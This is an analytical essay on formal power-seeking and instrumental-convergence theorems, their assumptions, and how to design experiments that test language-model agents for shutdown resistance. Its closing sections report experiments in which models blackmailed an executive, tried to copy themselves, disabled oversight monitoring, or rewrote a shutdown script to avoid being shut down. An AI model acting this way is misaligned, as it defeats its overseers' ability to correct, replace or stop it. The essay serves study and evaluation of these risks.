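The first result is that states with more options tend to have more POWER. Suppose the visit distributions available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with some states swapped for others. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second at every discount rate. Options that are never uniquely best don't count. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two states never does strictly better by alternating between them than by staying in the better one.

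The second result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other. Then the action leading to the larger part is optimal for most reward functions.

A relabelled copy has to match the original step by step, which few environments allow. Even the example fails this condition when γ is below 1, because the agent reaches Off in one step and A, B or C in two. An agent with γ close to 0 would look only one step ahead and compare Off with the entrance to the room, and each would be better half the time. Adding a corridor on the way to Off would restore the match.

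Timing doesn't matter to perfectly patient agents, so Turner and colleagues prove a version that compares only where agents can end up. This version covers the example with γ = 1 and supports their claim about shutdown. It implies that a patient agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay forever. This applies equally to Off and A, each of which has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 assignments, so the theorem doesn't single out shutdown as especially undesirable.

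Unlike other states, shutdown is one the agent can't leave, so any policy that ends elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues contrast this with a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. An optimal robot probably won't settle on that exact spot, but it may cross it on its way somewhere else. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many that are nothing like the game's usual score.

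Optimal agents don't always take the action with more POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which going north gives an agent access to three end states, and going north-east gives it access to only two of those three. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to 2/3. North is optimal only a third of the time, because north-east is the shorter route to the two end states that both can reach. The theorem about patient agents applies most cleanly to a fork, where each action leads to a separate set of end states, as in the choice between Off and the room.

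Turner's informal account of the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes a Tic-Tac-Toe position where five moves would end the game at once and a sixth would leave five further outcomes open. If the rewards of the outcomes are random, the sixth move is best 50 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Prolonging the game is therefore much more likely to be optimal than any one move that ends it, but no more likely than those five moves combined. The account also compares POWER to money, which people usually acquire in order to spend. The agent in the room example likewise gives up B and C when it goes to A. The theorems therefore don't imply that an agent will keep accumulating power indefinitely.

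That account describes an early version of the paper, whose theorems required the rewards of different states to be independent and identically distributed. The published version uses permutations and no longer needs this assumption. Some objections to the early version therefore don't apply to the published one, so assessments of the theorems should specify the version.

### An earlier model based on resources

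Benson-Tilsen and Soares had modelled the problem differently in 2016. Their universe is divided into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among the regions. Some actions require resources and some produce new ones. Resources can include energy, matter and technology. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and always follows the feasible strategy that makes the sum of these utilities highest.

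The main theorem concerns a region whose state does not itself affect the agent's utility. Suppose that the agent can do something there that yields more resources than it uses, as building solar panels does when they return more energy than it took to make them. Suppose also that the resources gained would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. Then every optimal strategy includes at least one action that produces resources from that region.

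Caring slightly about the region doesn't change this. For example, suppose the agent could reach a utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. If its utility for the region itself varies by at most 3, it will still take resources from there. If that utility varies by 5, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, but this theorem proves less. An agent could satisfy it with a single resource-producing action, such as putting up one solar panel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do derive near-total consumption in a worked example called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip a digit, and its utility depends on the number of ones in the regions it values. In a region it doesn't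 value, it burns all the digits, or all but one, provided the other regions start with enough zeros. In a region it does value, it burns digits or sets them to one until at most one zero remains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent would not leave a human-inhabited region alone, whether or not it cared about that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what every optimal strategy of a particular agent will include, provided that the agent can get useful resources without giving up too much. Turner points out in his informal account that it is a big assumption that goals depend on resources, and that one still has to explain what counts as a resource. The model with permuted rewards, by Turner and colleagues, does without this assumption, but its result holds only for most permutations of a goal and may be false of any particular agent.

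### What the theorems assume

Both models assume that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues note that, by their definition, a person therefore has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. They sketch an alternative measure that counts only the policies the agent knows how to find. On that measure, an agent may gain more power by going to a place it understands than by going to one with better options it would never discover. They acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise say that practical algorithms must rely on approximations, and that their model can't show when such an algorithm would begin to strip a region of resources.

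The theorems also treat the reward or utility function as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, however, developers use reward to adjust a system during training, and the trained system may not pursue it. Turner later called the treatment of reward in his informal account badly unrealistic.

Turner and colleagues count every permutation of the rewards once, but developers do not choose rewards at random. Suppose developers want an agent to accept shutdown, and they succeed in giving Off the highest reward nine times out of ten. The other time, the rewards are in random order, so Off still has a one-in-four chance of getting the highest. Shutdown would then be optimal for 92.5 percent of the agents they build, although the room is still optimal under 18 of the 24 permutations. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are likelier than others in practice and that designers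 usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the modeller distinguishes nine ways of being off, according to what remains in the agent's memory, and lets each have its own reward. There are now twelve end states, and if the agent can choose among the nine, shutdown is optimal in three quarters of the permutations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a similar construction to criticise the theorems. A defender can reply that the division is not arbitrary, because the design of a real system determines which situations can have different rewards. But then anyone applying the theorem has to examine the design first.

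If rewards can depend on the agent's entire history, the tendency may disappear. For example, a model might record every action over a fixed number of steps, including actions that have no effect because the agent is off. If the same number of actions is available at every step, equally many histories follow from shutdown and from entering the room, so a count of permutations favours neither choice.

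### What the theorems leave out

Neither model includes training. The agent does not learn its goal from data, and no developer observes and corrects its behaviour. The theorems therefore cannot show whether training would produce a given goal readily or almost never.

The definition of POWER also doesn't account for harm to people. It doesn't distinguish between an agent that gains POWER by entering an empty room and one that gains it by taking something people need. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suppose that people live in one of the regions, and argue that what people want there is complicated and unlikely to match what the agent wants. This is an argument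 about the world and not part of any theorem.

Finally, the theorems don't estimate how likely anyone is to build a system of the kind they describe, or when it might exist. Turner and colleagues explicitly make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. The figure of 18 out of 24 is a proportion of reward assignments in one small environment. It would be a 75 percent chance of avoiding shutdown only if an agent in that environment were optimal and patient, and its rewards were equally likely to be in any order.

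## Deriving predictions about trained systems from the theorems

The theorems show that most permutations of a reward function favour staying on over shutting down. A testable prediction has a different form: if someone tries to switch off this particular system, it will try to stop them. Getting from one to the other takes at least five bridging assumptions:

- Goal: training has given the system something that works like a reward function, and its choices depend on it.
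- Competence: the system can recognise that a shutdown is coming and find a way to prevent it.
- Options: the system can bring about more outcomes if it keeps running, and its goal reaches far enough into the future for this to matter.
- Draw: training was not especially likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown.
- Cost: by the system's own measure, preventing shutdown costs less than it gains.

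The original theorems define the agent as optimal, so they assume both that it has a goal and that it pursues that goal competently. They also count every permutation once, so they don't show what training tends to produce. Two later papers replace these stipulations with assumptions closer to how developers make AI systems.

### Systems that don't choose optimally

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli ask whether the agent has to be optimal. They describe a decision-maker as a function that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes. A decision-maker is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

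The optimal agent choosing between Off and the room is retargetable in this sense, because swapping the reward of Off with that of A, B or C makes it enter the room instead.

The general theorem applies if n such rearrangements never produce the same setting twice and produce only settings in the range under consideration. At least n times as many settings then favour the second set of outcomes as favour the first. The proof swaps values in the same way as before, but it doesn't require the agent to pick the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a Pac-Man rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the result, so n is 5, even though the rule has no goal. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem implies nothing about it.

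Choosing a final outcome at random also meets the definition. This is different from choosing each action at random, as Turner and Tadepalli point out. An agent that chose each action at random would hardly be seeking power, and a Pac-Man who moved this way would probably soon run into a ghost. The theorem doesn't require optimal choice, but anyone who applies it must still assume that the system can reach the outcomes being counted.

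Assessors must also decide what the parameter controls. Suppose an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions at the start and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If changing the parameter changes only which first action the agent prefers, then under most settings it chooses one of the other four actions and dies. If changing the parameter changes which final outcome the agent prefers, then under most settings it climbs down the ladder, because most outcomes lie beyond it. The same mathematics gives opposite predictions in the two cases, so an assessor has to find out which kind of retargeting a system allows before looking at its behaviour.

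The game also illustrates how retargetability depends on the training algorithm. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for the items a player holds at the end. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train a player that leaves the first room, whatever rewards the items carry. They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. If it trains a player to stay in the first room and take a key because the key is worth more than a sword in another room, then swapping the two rewards makes it train a player that leaves to get the sword. They conclude that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable.

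Avoiding retargetable systems would probably be impractical for developers, because people want training methods that work for many tasks. A method that produced the same behaviour whatever the reward would be of little use.

They predict that once reinforcement learning reaches a certain level of capability, trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world. In 2022 they wrote that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because no agent could learn the complex actions needed to keep itself running against its designers' wishes. So the lack of resistance to shutdown at that time isn't evidence against their prediction. One step in their argument, which they call speculation, is that highly capable agents may pursue internally represented goals and that different rewards would produce different goals.

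An assessor can test whether the theorem applies by training the same kind of system many times with different rewards. If every version accepts shutdown, perhaps because earlier training taught them all to imitate cooperative people, the system isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply. The theory also implies that, in a given environment, the share of reward settings that lead to survival should tend to rise as the training algorithm improves. Researchers could check this in games, without building anything dangerous.

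The theorem's condition can also fail because of the range of settings developers use. Suppose they only use rewards under which shutdown is best whenever an operator requests it. Swapping the reward for shutdown with another would then produce a setting that nobody uses, so the condition would fail. The earlier reply that such rewards may be hard to specify is a claim about developers, who can test it by checking how often their rewards have unwanted effects.

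### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to describe what training does to an agent's goal. It assumes that the agent learns some goal, not necessarily the training reward, and represents this goal as a reward function. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The paper also assumes that training is equally likely to pick any member of this set.

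In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit this training equally well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation although the feedback in training was correct.

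Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in a situation that never came up in training. One action shuts it down, and it collects the reward of the shutdown state once. Its other actions lead to further new states, some of which it can revisit indefinitely. Rewards are never negative, and the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training. The rewards of these new states therefore didn't affect its behaviour in training, and swapping them gives another goal that fits the training data.

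Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10 and a state X has a reward of 3. If the agent goes to X and keeps returning, its discounted visits add up to 2. X then yields 6 in total, and if no other option yields more than 10, the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown yields 3 and X yields 20, so the agent avoids shutdown. With n states like X, there are n such swaps, and each gives a different goal. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is half of them if n is 1 and 90 percent if n is 9.

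A state counts towards n only if the discounted visits to it add up to more than 1, and that sum depends on the agent's patience. If an agent can reach a state on its sixth step and then stay there, the sum is about 0.06 at a discount rate of 0.5 and 5.9 at a discount rate of 0.9. More patient agents should therefore avoid shutdown under more of the compatible goals.

Unlike the earlier model, this one makes two assumptions that favour staying on. An agent that shuts down collects the Off state's reward only once, whereas in the earlier model it stayed in that state and kept collecting the reward. The model also bans negative rewards, which rules out cases where an agent loses points at every step and may do best by shutting down early.

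The assumption that training draws goals at random leads to unusually precise predictions. Researchers could separately train many agents in a small simulated world and place each in a new situation with nine states it can revisit. If training drew goals uniformly from the compatible set, each agent would have at most a 10 percent chance of shutting down, and the probability that three agents would all do so is at most 0.001. A rival model might predict that agents learn to follow instructions in training and will obey a new request to shut down 90 percent of the time. Under that model, the probability that all three shut down is 0.729, so the Bayes factor would be at least 729 in favour of the rival. Someone who had thought the uniform draw nine times as likely as the rival would now think the rival at least 81 times as likely.

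CoinRun is already evidence against a uniform draw from the compatible set. Under the formal definition, that set includes goals that give arbitrary rewards to every screen the agent has never seen, and these greatly outnumber the simple ones. An agent with such a goal would probably have behaved erratically when researchers moved the coin. The real agent ran to the end of the level, as it had in training. It had learned the wrong goal, but one that extended its training in a simple way.

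Krakovna and Kramar call the uniform draw a simplifying assumption and ask for further work on relaxing it. A less even draw might lead to the same conclusion. With nine states to revisit, the agent would reach a 50 percent chance of shutting down only if each goal that favours shutdown were nine times as likely as each goal that doesn't. CoinRun also shows that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee the intended goal. But predicting whether an agent would resist shutdown requires knowing which simple extensions of its training favour staying on, and that can't be determined by counting.

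The proof also requires the situation to be new, so it doesn't apply to shutdown if developers regularly shut the agent down during training. Shutting down a deployed system could still count as new because it differs from shutdown in training, but almost every input to a deployed system differs a little from its training data. If all of these inputs counted as new states with arbitrary rewards, we should expect trained systems to behave erratically most of the time, and they don't. Anyone who applies the theorem therefore has to define "new" more narrowly.

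### Choices that power doesn't predict

Even if an agent has a random goal and perfect competence, it may be impossible to say which choice it is more likely to make. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries available in them, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. An agent with a randomly generated utility function is then more likely to choose the more powerful position.

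Survival fits this pattern with a little idealisation. A surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, as a destroyed agent must. If doing nothing leads to the same lottery whether or not the agent survives, survival offers everything that destruction does and more. Tarsney also identifies a stronger case, in which the more powerful position lets the agent improve on any lottery available in the other position by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the more powerful position, and will accept some small risk to reach it.

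But most real choices involve a trade-off. A system that resists shutdown may keep its ability to act but lose its operators' trust, and with it some outcomes it could reach only with their help. Each choice then offers some outcomes that the other doesn't. Tarsney extends his definition to some of these cases by permuting the outcomes, but he also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

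The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving each of the other four with a probability of 1/4. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/7, leaving each of the other four with a probability of 1/7.

An easily pleased agent values four outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1. Boosting a good one leaves the bad outcome with a probability of 1/7, for an expected utility of 6/7, so the agent prefers to remove the bad outcome. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and four at 0. Removing a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/4, and boosting the good one gives it 3/7, so it prefers to boost.

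Both agents can be random in the sense that every outcome was equally likely to be the exceptional one. The theory doesn't specify how a random agent's utilities are distributed, so we can't use it alone to predict which position the agent would choose. When a system faces such a choice, an assessor shouldn't count either result for or against instrumental convergence. Before testing for shutdown resistance, the assessor therefore has to show that staying on offers the system more, and record what it would lose.

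Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has access to every lottery, so no other position can be better for it, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But if future AI systems share the world with many other powerful parties, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options, the theory may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

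This exception is a defender's best answer to the objection, because people worry most about systems with a real chance of gaining overwhelming power. It also means that the theory makes its clearest predictions about situations that nobody should create outside a simulation. Tarsney observes that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but a prediction of 50 percent is very hard to test with one event.

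He also gives an example of power that takes nothing away from anyone else. Some friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one party's power is at least partly another's loss, but the definition of power doesn't guarantee this.

### Which choices random desires favour

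In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from similar assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes some of her choices more likely than others. He finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources.

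Suppose Sia makes a single choice between a world in which she survives and one in which she doesn't. If her desires for each world come from the same random distribution, she is equally likely to prefer either, so survival has no advantage. It gains one if it leads to further choices, or if a surviving Sia could still bring about the world in which she had died. Tarsney assumes something like the latter when he says that a surviving agent can choose to do nothing. The two philosophers' results therefore seem compatible, and a tester should ask what the system could still do if it survived.

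When Sia has n options, Gallow counts her as biased towards any option she chooses with a probability above 1/n. With ten options, even a 15 percent chance of choosing one is enough. To detect such a small bias in a trained system, a researcher would need many trials and a good estimate of how often the system would choose each option without the bias.

Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, collecting resources would delay the milk. Some defenders answer that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about Sia's desires.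 The defenders seem partly right, since a more capable agent can obtain the same resources in less time, and time matters for many goals. But greater speed would not persuade an agent that disliked the act of taking resources.

Philosophers also disagree about parts of the argument that Gallow accepts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Experimenters also need such an account to decide whether an AI system's action was a means to its goal.

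### How much a count can establish

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

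An agent with several goals may not pursue something useful if its other goals count against it. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he says that the theorems by Turner and his co-authors and by Krakovna and Kramar concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and don't directly show that agents will pursue power.

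If the aim is only to predict whether a system will resist shutdown, goal pursuit is enough, and the theorems address the right behaviour. Defenders can add that shutdown resistance matters even if a system does not aim to dominate anyone, because switching a system off is an obvious way to correct a mistake. But shutdown resistance in an experiment is not by itself evidence of catastrophic goal pursuit.

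Thorstad challenges the counting with a case he calls Dreamland, which works like the earlier example with nine ways of being off. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

He argues that defenders have two possible responses, and that both weaken their case. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, and so treat Dreamland much like shutdown, they can no longer infer what the agent will do from a count of states.

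It seems best to accept the second response and count only the differences that training makes the agent care about. These probably include whether a house gets built but not which sheep the agent is counting. This relies on a claim about training that is not part of the theorem. Researchers could test it by adding a Dreamland to a simulated environment and gradually enlarging it. If more agents entered as Dreamland grew, the number of states would matter as the theorem suggests. If the number of agents entering stayed the same, researchers would have to find out which differences the agents cared about.

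Thorstad also argues that permuted values reveal little about an agent's actual values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers describes someone who likes robbing old ladies, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. Similarly, an AI system may have been very likely to learn values that favour shutdown, even if most permutations of those values don't. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that a model that assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they should use some judgement.

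Defenders can answer that people acquire decent values through a process that usually works, whereas nobody has shown that AI training is equally reliable. The CoinRun agent did learn the wrong goal even though its feedback was correct. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand morality and instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. As with GPT-4's answers to moral questions, its answer is better evidence of understanding than of motivation. Thorstad also claims that no known case of misgeneralisation is remotely severe enough to support catastrophic goal pursuit. That claim is more useful here because new observations could overturn it.

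### The wider dispute over counting arguments

Krakovna and Kramar's argument is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The best-known dispute about such arguments concerns scheming, in which an AI system plans to escape or gain power while pretending to share people's aims.

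The researcher Joe Carlsmith argued in a report that many different goals could lead a system to scheme, whereas a system that earns high reward without scheming needs a much more specific goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that similar reasoning gives the wrong answer about neural networks in general. Many possible networks fit their training examples but fail on new ones, which is known as overfitting, and only a few do well on both. Counting these networks would therefore suggest that training usually produces overfitting. In practice, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors, usually produces networks that do well on new examples. Belrose and Pope also criticised the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to each possibility when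 there is no reason to prefer any of them.

Carlsmith replied that he doesn't rely on strict indifference. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should think it fairly likely that he had Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he recently went golfing in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema, but this should hardly change our guess about his meal. We should change that guess if we learned that he had sought out Mexican restaurants in another city full of Chinese ones.

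Carlsmith argues that the success of neural networks on new examples shows that training favours networks with some property, but critics still have to identify that property and show that schemers lack it. If the property is behaving consistently on old and new examples, a schemer may have it too, because it pursues the same hidden goal throughout. If the property is simplicity, a schemer's goal might be simple. Other defenders add that people worked hard to prevent overfitting, so its absence today doesn't show that it was never reasonable to expect.

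The reply refutes the claim that counting arguments provide no evidence. It doesn't justify the uniform draw, because the draw's proportions depend on giving every compatible goal the same probability, and Carlsmith concedes that his own version of the counting argument isn't very rigorous. He also agrees that good evidence about which goals training favours could quickly outweigh a count. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how worried to be before such evidence arrives. A count can justify looking for shutdown resistance, but it can't establish how likely a particular system is to show it.

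Each claim below therefore comes with the assumption that connects it to trained systems and an observation that would count against applying it to them.

| Claim | Bridging assumption | Observation expected | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reward settings favour keeping options open (Turner and Tadepalli) | Changing the reward changes which final outcomes the trained system brings about | Better training algorithms lead to survival under more reward settings | Capable systems accept shutdown whatever the reward |
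| Most goals that fit the training data favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation (Krakovna and Kramar) | Training picks evenly among those goals, and the agent is patient | At least n/(n + 1) of separately trained agents avoid shutdown | Far fewer avoid it, or the share stays below n/(n + 1) as n grows |
| Agents tend to choose positions that offer strictly more (Tarsney) | The system maximises expected utility, and staying on offers everything that shutdown does | Systems stay on more often than not when it costs them nothing | Systems shut down more often than not, although staying on is free and they understand this |
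| Near-absolute power attracts almost any agent (Tarsney) | The system could really obtain it, and has no aversion to it | In a simulation, systems accept some risk to gain near-total control | Systems turn it down when it is cheap and their goals are otherwise out of reach |
| Agents favour choices that lead to more choices (Gallow) | The system plans ahead, and its desires are close to random | Systems take such options more often than 1/n of the time | They take them no more often than other options |
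| The number of reachable states predicts what agents do (the target of Thorstad's Dreamland case) | The system's goal distinguishes between the states in the count | More agents enter Dreamland as it grows | Enlarging Dreamland makes no difference |

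## Testing for instrumental goals in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model given a multi-step task and tools for carrying it out, such as access to files or email. It can read a message announcing its own shutdown and may be able to interfere with it, so it is much closer than a chess engine to the kind of system Omohundro described. Since late 2024, several research groups have put agents in this position, and some of the agents interfered.

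Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect that. So would several less interesting explanations, which is why the interference alone settles very little.

### Two versions of the claim and three rivals

People use "instrumental convergence" for two different claims about these agents. A researcher behind Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, which investigates why agents resist shutdown, drew the distinction in the discussion below it. The narrow claim is that an agent resists shutdown because it would prevent the agent from finishing its current task, and only for as long as that remains true. The general claim is that training has given the agent a tendency to keep itself running whatever its current task is.

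Both versions compete with at least three other explanations:

- Role-play: the prompt resembles a familiar story in which an AI learns that people plan to replace it, and the model continues the story.
- Confusion: the prompt tells the model to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown, and the model can't tell which matters more, or takes the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle.
- Imitation: the training data contain many texts about AI systems that fight for survival, and the model has learned that this is how an AI behaves.

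Role-play and imitation are hard to separate, because a model must have learned a story before it can continue it. But role-play should stop when the prompt no longer resembles the story, while imitation of a learned idea of how an AI behaves might also affect how the model acts as an ordinary assistant.

An experimenter can schedule shutdown for a point when it no longer interferes with the task, state clearly that shutdown takes priority, or remove the dramatic elements from the scenario. The explanations predict different results after each change.

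| Explanation | Shutdown no longer interferes with the task | Instructions put shutdown first | Dramatic cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow instrumental reasoning | Accepts shutdown | Accepts, if it gives instructions more weight than the task | Still resists |
| General tendency to survive | Still resists | Resists at least sometimes | Still resists |
| Role-play | Resists if the story calls for it | Depends on whether the instruction changes the character | Stops resisting |
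| Confusion | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Still resists while the instructions conflict |
| Imitation of texts about dangerous AI | Resists if the situation resembles the texts | Resists less | Resists less, unless the lesson has spread widely |

Narrow instrumental reasoning and confusion would produce almost the same behavior under these three changes, so the changes can't easily distinguish them. A fourth change might, if the prompt contained an equally muddled pair of instructions but the forbidden action wouldn't help with the task. For example, an early message could tell the agent to allow the deletion of an old log file, and a later notice could announce that the next command will delete it. A confused agent should interfere with the deletion about as often as it interferes with a shutdown, while an agent that reasons about means and ends should leave the file alone.

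### Why a dull control is worth more than a dramatic scenario

Suppose a researcher runs a scenario with threatening emails and an imminent shutdown, and the agent resists. Using invented numbers, say the probability of resistance is 0.6 if the agent is engaged in narrow instrumental reasoning and 0.5 if it is role-playing. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now put the probability of instrumental reasoning at about 55 percent.

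The researcher then removes the story. A routine maintenance notice says that the machine will stop in two minutes, and the task still needs ten. Staying on is as useful as before, so if the agent reasons instrumentally, the probability that it resists might still be 0.5. If it was role-playing, the probability is only 0.05, because there is no longer a character to play. Resistance would therefore favour instrumental reasoning by a factor of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, and the same person's confidence in that explanation would rise from 50 to about 91 percent. Accepting the shutdown would favour role-play by a factor of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

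Repeating the dramatic scenario a thousand times would be a poor substitute for running the control. A thousand runs would easily distinguish the two explanations if one implied a rate of exactly 60 percent and the other exactly 50, but nobody can derive such precise figures from either. If both are compatible with any rate from 30 to 90 percent, an accurate measurement of 60 percent would not help decide between them.

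### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), tested 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. According to Chin's review of such tests, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), each model had an ordinary business goal and access to the email of a fictional company. In one version, the model found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. When the researchers had removed the less harmful options, most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar.

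Nearly every explanation in the table could account for this result. Staying on helped the model achieve its goal, which is consistent with instrumental convergence. But the scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and only one way out, so the model may have been imitating fiction.

When the researchers told the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information, the behaviour became less common but didn't stop. That instruction was clear, so confusion about instructions can't be the whole explanation. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real rather than as a test. This is some evidence against the simplest role-play explanation, that a model misbehaves because it recognises the scenario as fiction.

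However, the experimenters did not control whether the models believed the scenario was real. A model may also have reasoned more carefully in the runs where it suspected a test, or a model playing a ruthless character may have written "this is real" as part of the role. Researchers could learn more by making some scenarios realistic and others obviously artificial, then comparing the results.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post raised another finding from the same study, which seems to indicate that models resisted replacement even when they had no specific goal. If so, instrumental reasoning about an assigned task can't explain all of the resistance, because in those cases replacement would not have interrupted a task. A general tendency to survive could explain it, as could role-play or imitation.

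Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, varied the strength of the goal in its December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1. According to Chin, when the model had a strongly worded goal and found internal messages saying that it would soon be replaced, it tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 percent of tests, and tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 percent. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable the monitoring system fell below 1 percent.

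Instrumental convergence predicts a fall of this kind, since a weaker goal gives an agent less reason to protect itself. The same fall would be expected if the model were simply obeying its prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prompt from this line of research that told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and added that "nothing else matters", so a model that takes those words literally is following its instructions.

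### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, ran a simpler test in May 2025. Models worked through a series of maths problems, and partway through they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut the machine down. When given no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it beforehand to allow itself to be shut down, it still rewrote or disabled the script in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

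Role-play is a weaker explanation here than it is for the blackmail, because this scenario has no villain and no secret to exploit. Confusion is more plausible, since the models were told to finish the problems and could not do so if they were shut down.

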